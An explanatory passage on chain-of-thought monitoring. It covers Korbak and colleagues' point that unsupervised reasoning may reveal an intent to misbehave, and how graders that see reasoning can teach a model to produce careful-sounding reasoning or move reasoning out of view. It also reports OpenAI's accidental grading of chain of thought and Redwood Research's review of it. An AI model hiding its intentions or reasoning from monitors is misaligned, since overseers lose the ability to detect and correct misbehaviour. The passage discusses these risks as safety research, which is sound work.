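The same argument applies to a model's chain of thought, where the case against supervising the explanation directly is stronger. Korbak and colleagues point out that a chain of thought not directly supervised in training may reveal things that the model learns to keep out of its outputs, including an intention to misbehave. Researchers can train a new probe on different data or another layer, but a model writes only one chain of thought for each answer. If training moves some of the reasoning out of the text, readers cannot recover it from the text.

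OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from the automated graders that score outputs in training. A grader that sees the reasoning can be influenced by it even if nobody asks the grader to assess it. Suppose a grader scores the bank's refusal letters and can also see how the model reached each decision. It may give a slightly higher score to a letter that follows careful-sounding reasoning, and the policy will learn to produce careful-sounding reasoning.

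OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought in some of the training of its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. That is reassuring about those training runs, but it does not show that such grading is safe in general, since the effect may depend on how often graders see the reasoning and how much it changes their scores.
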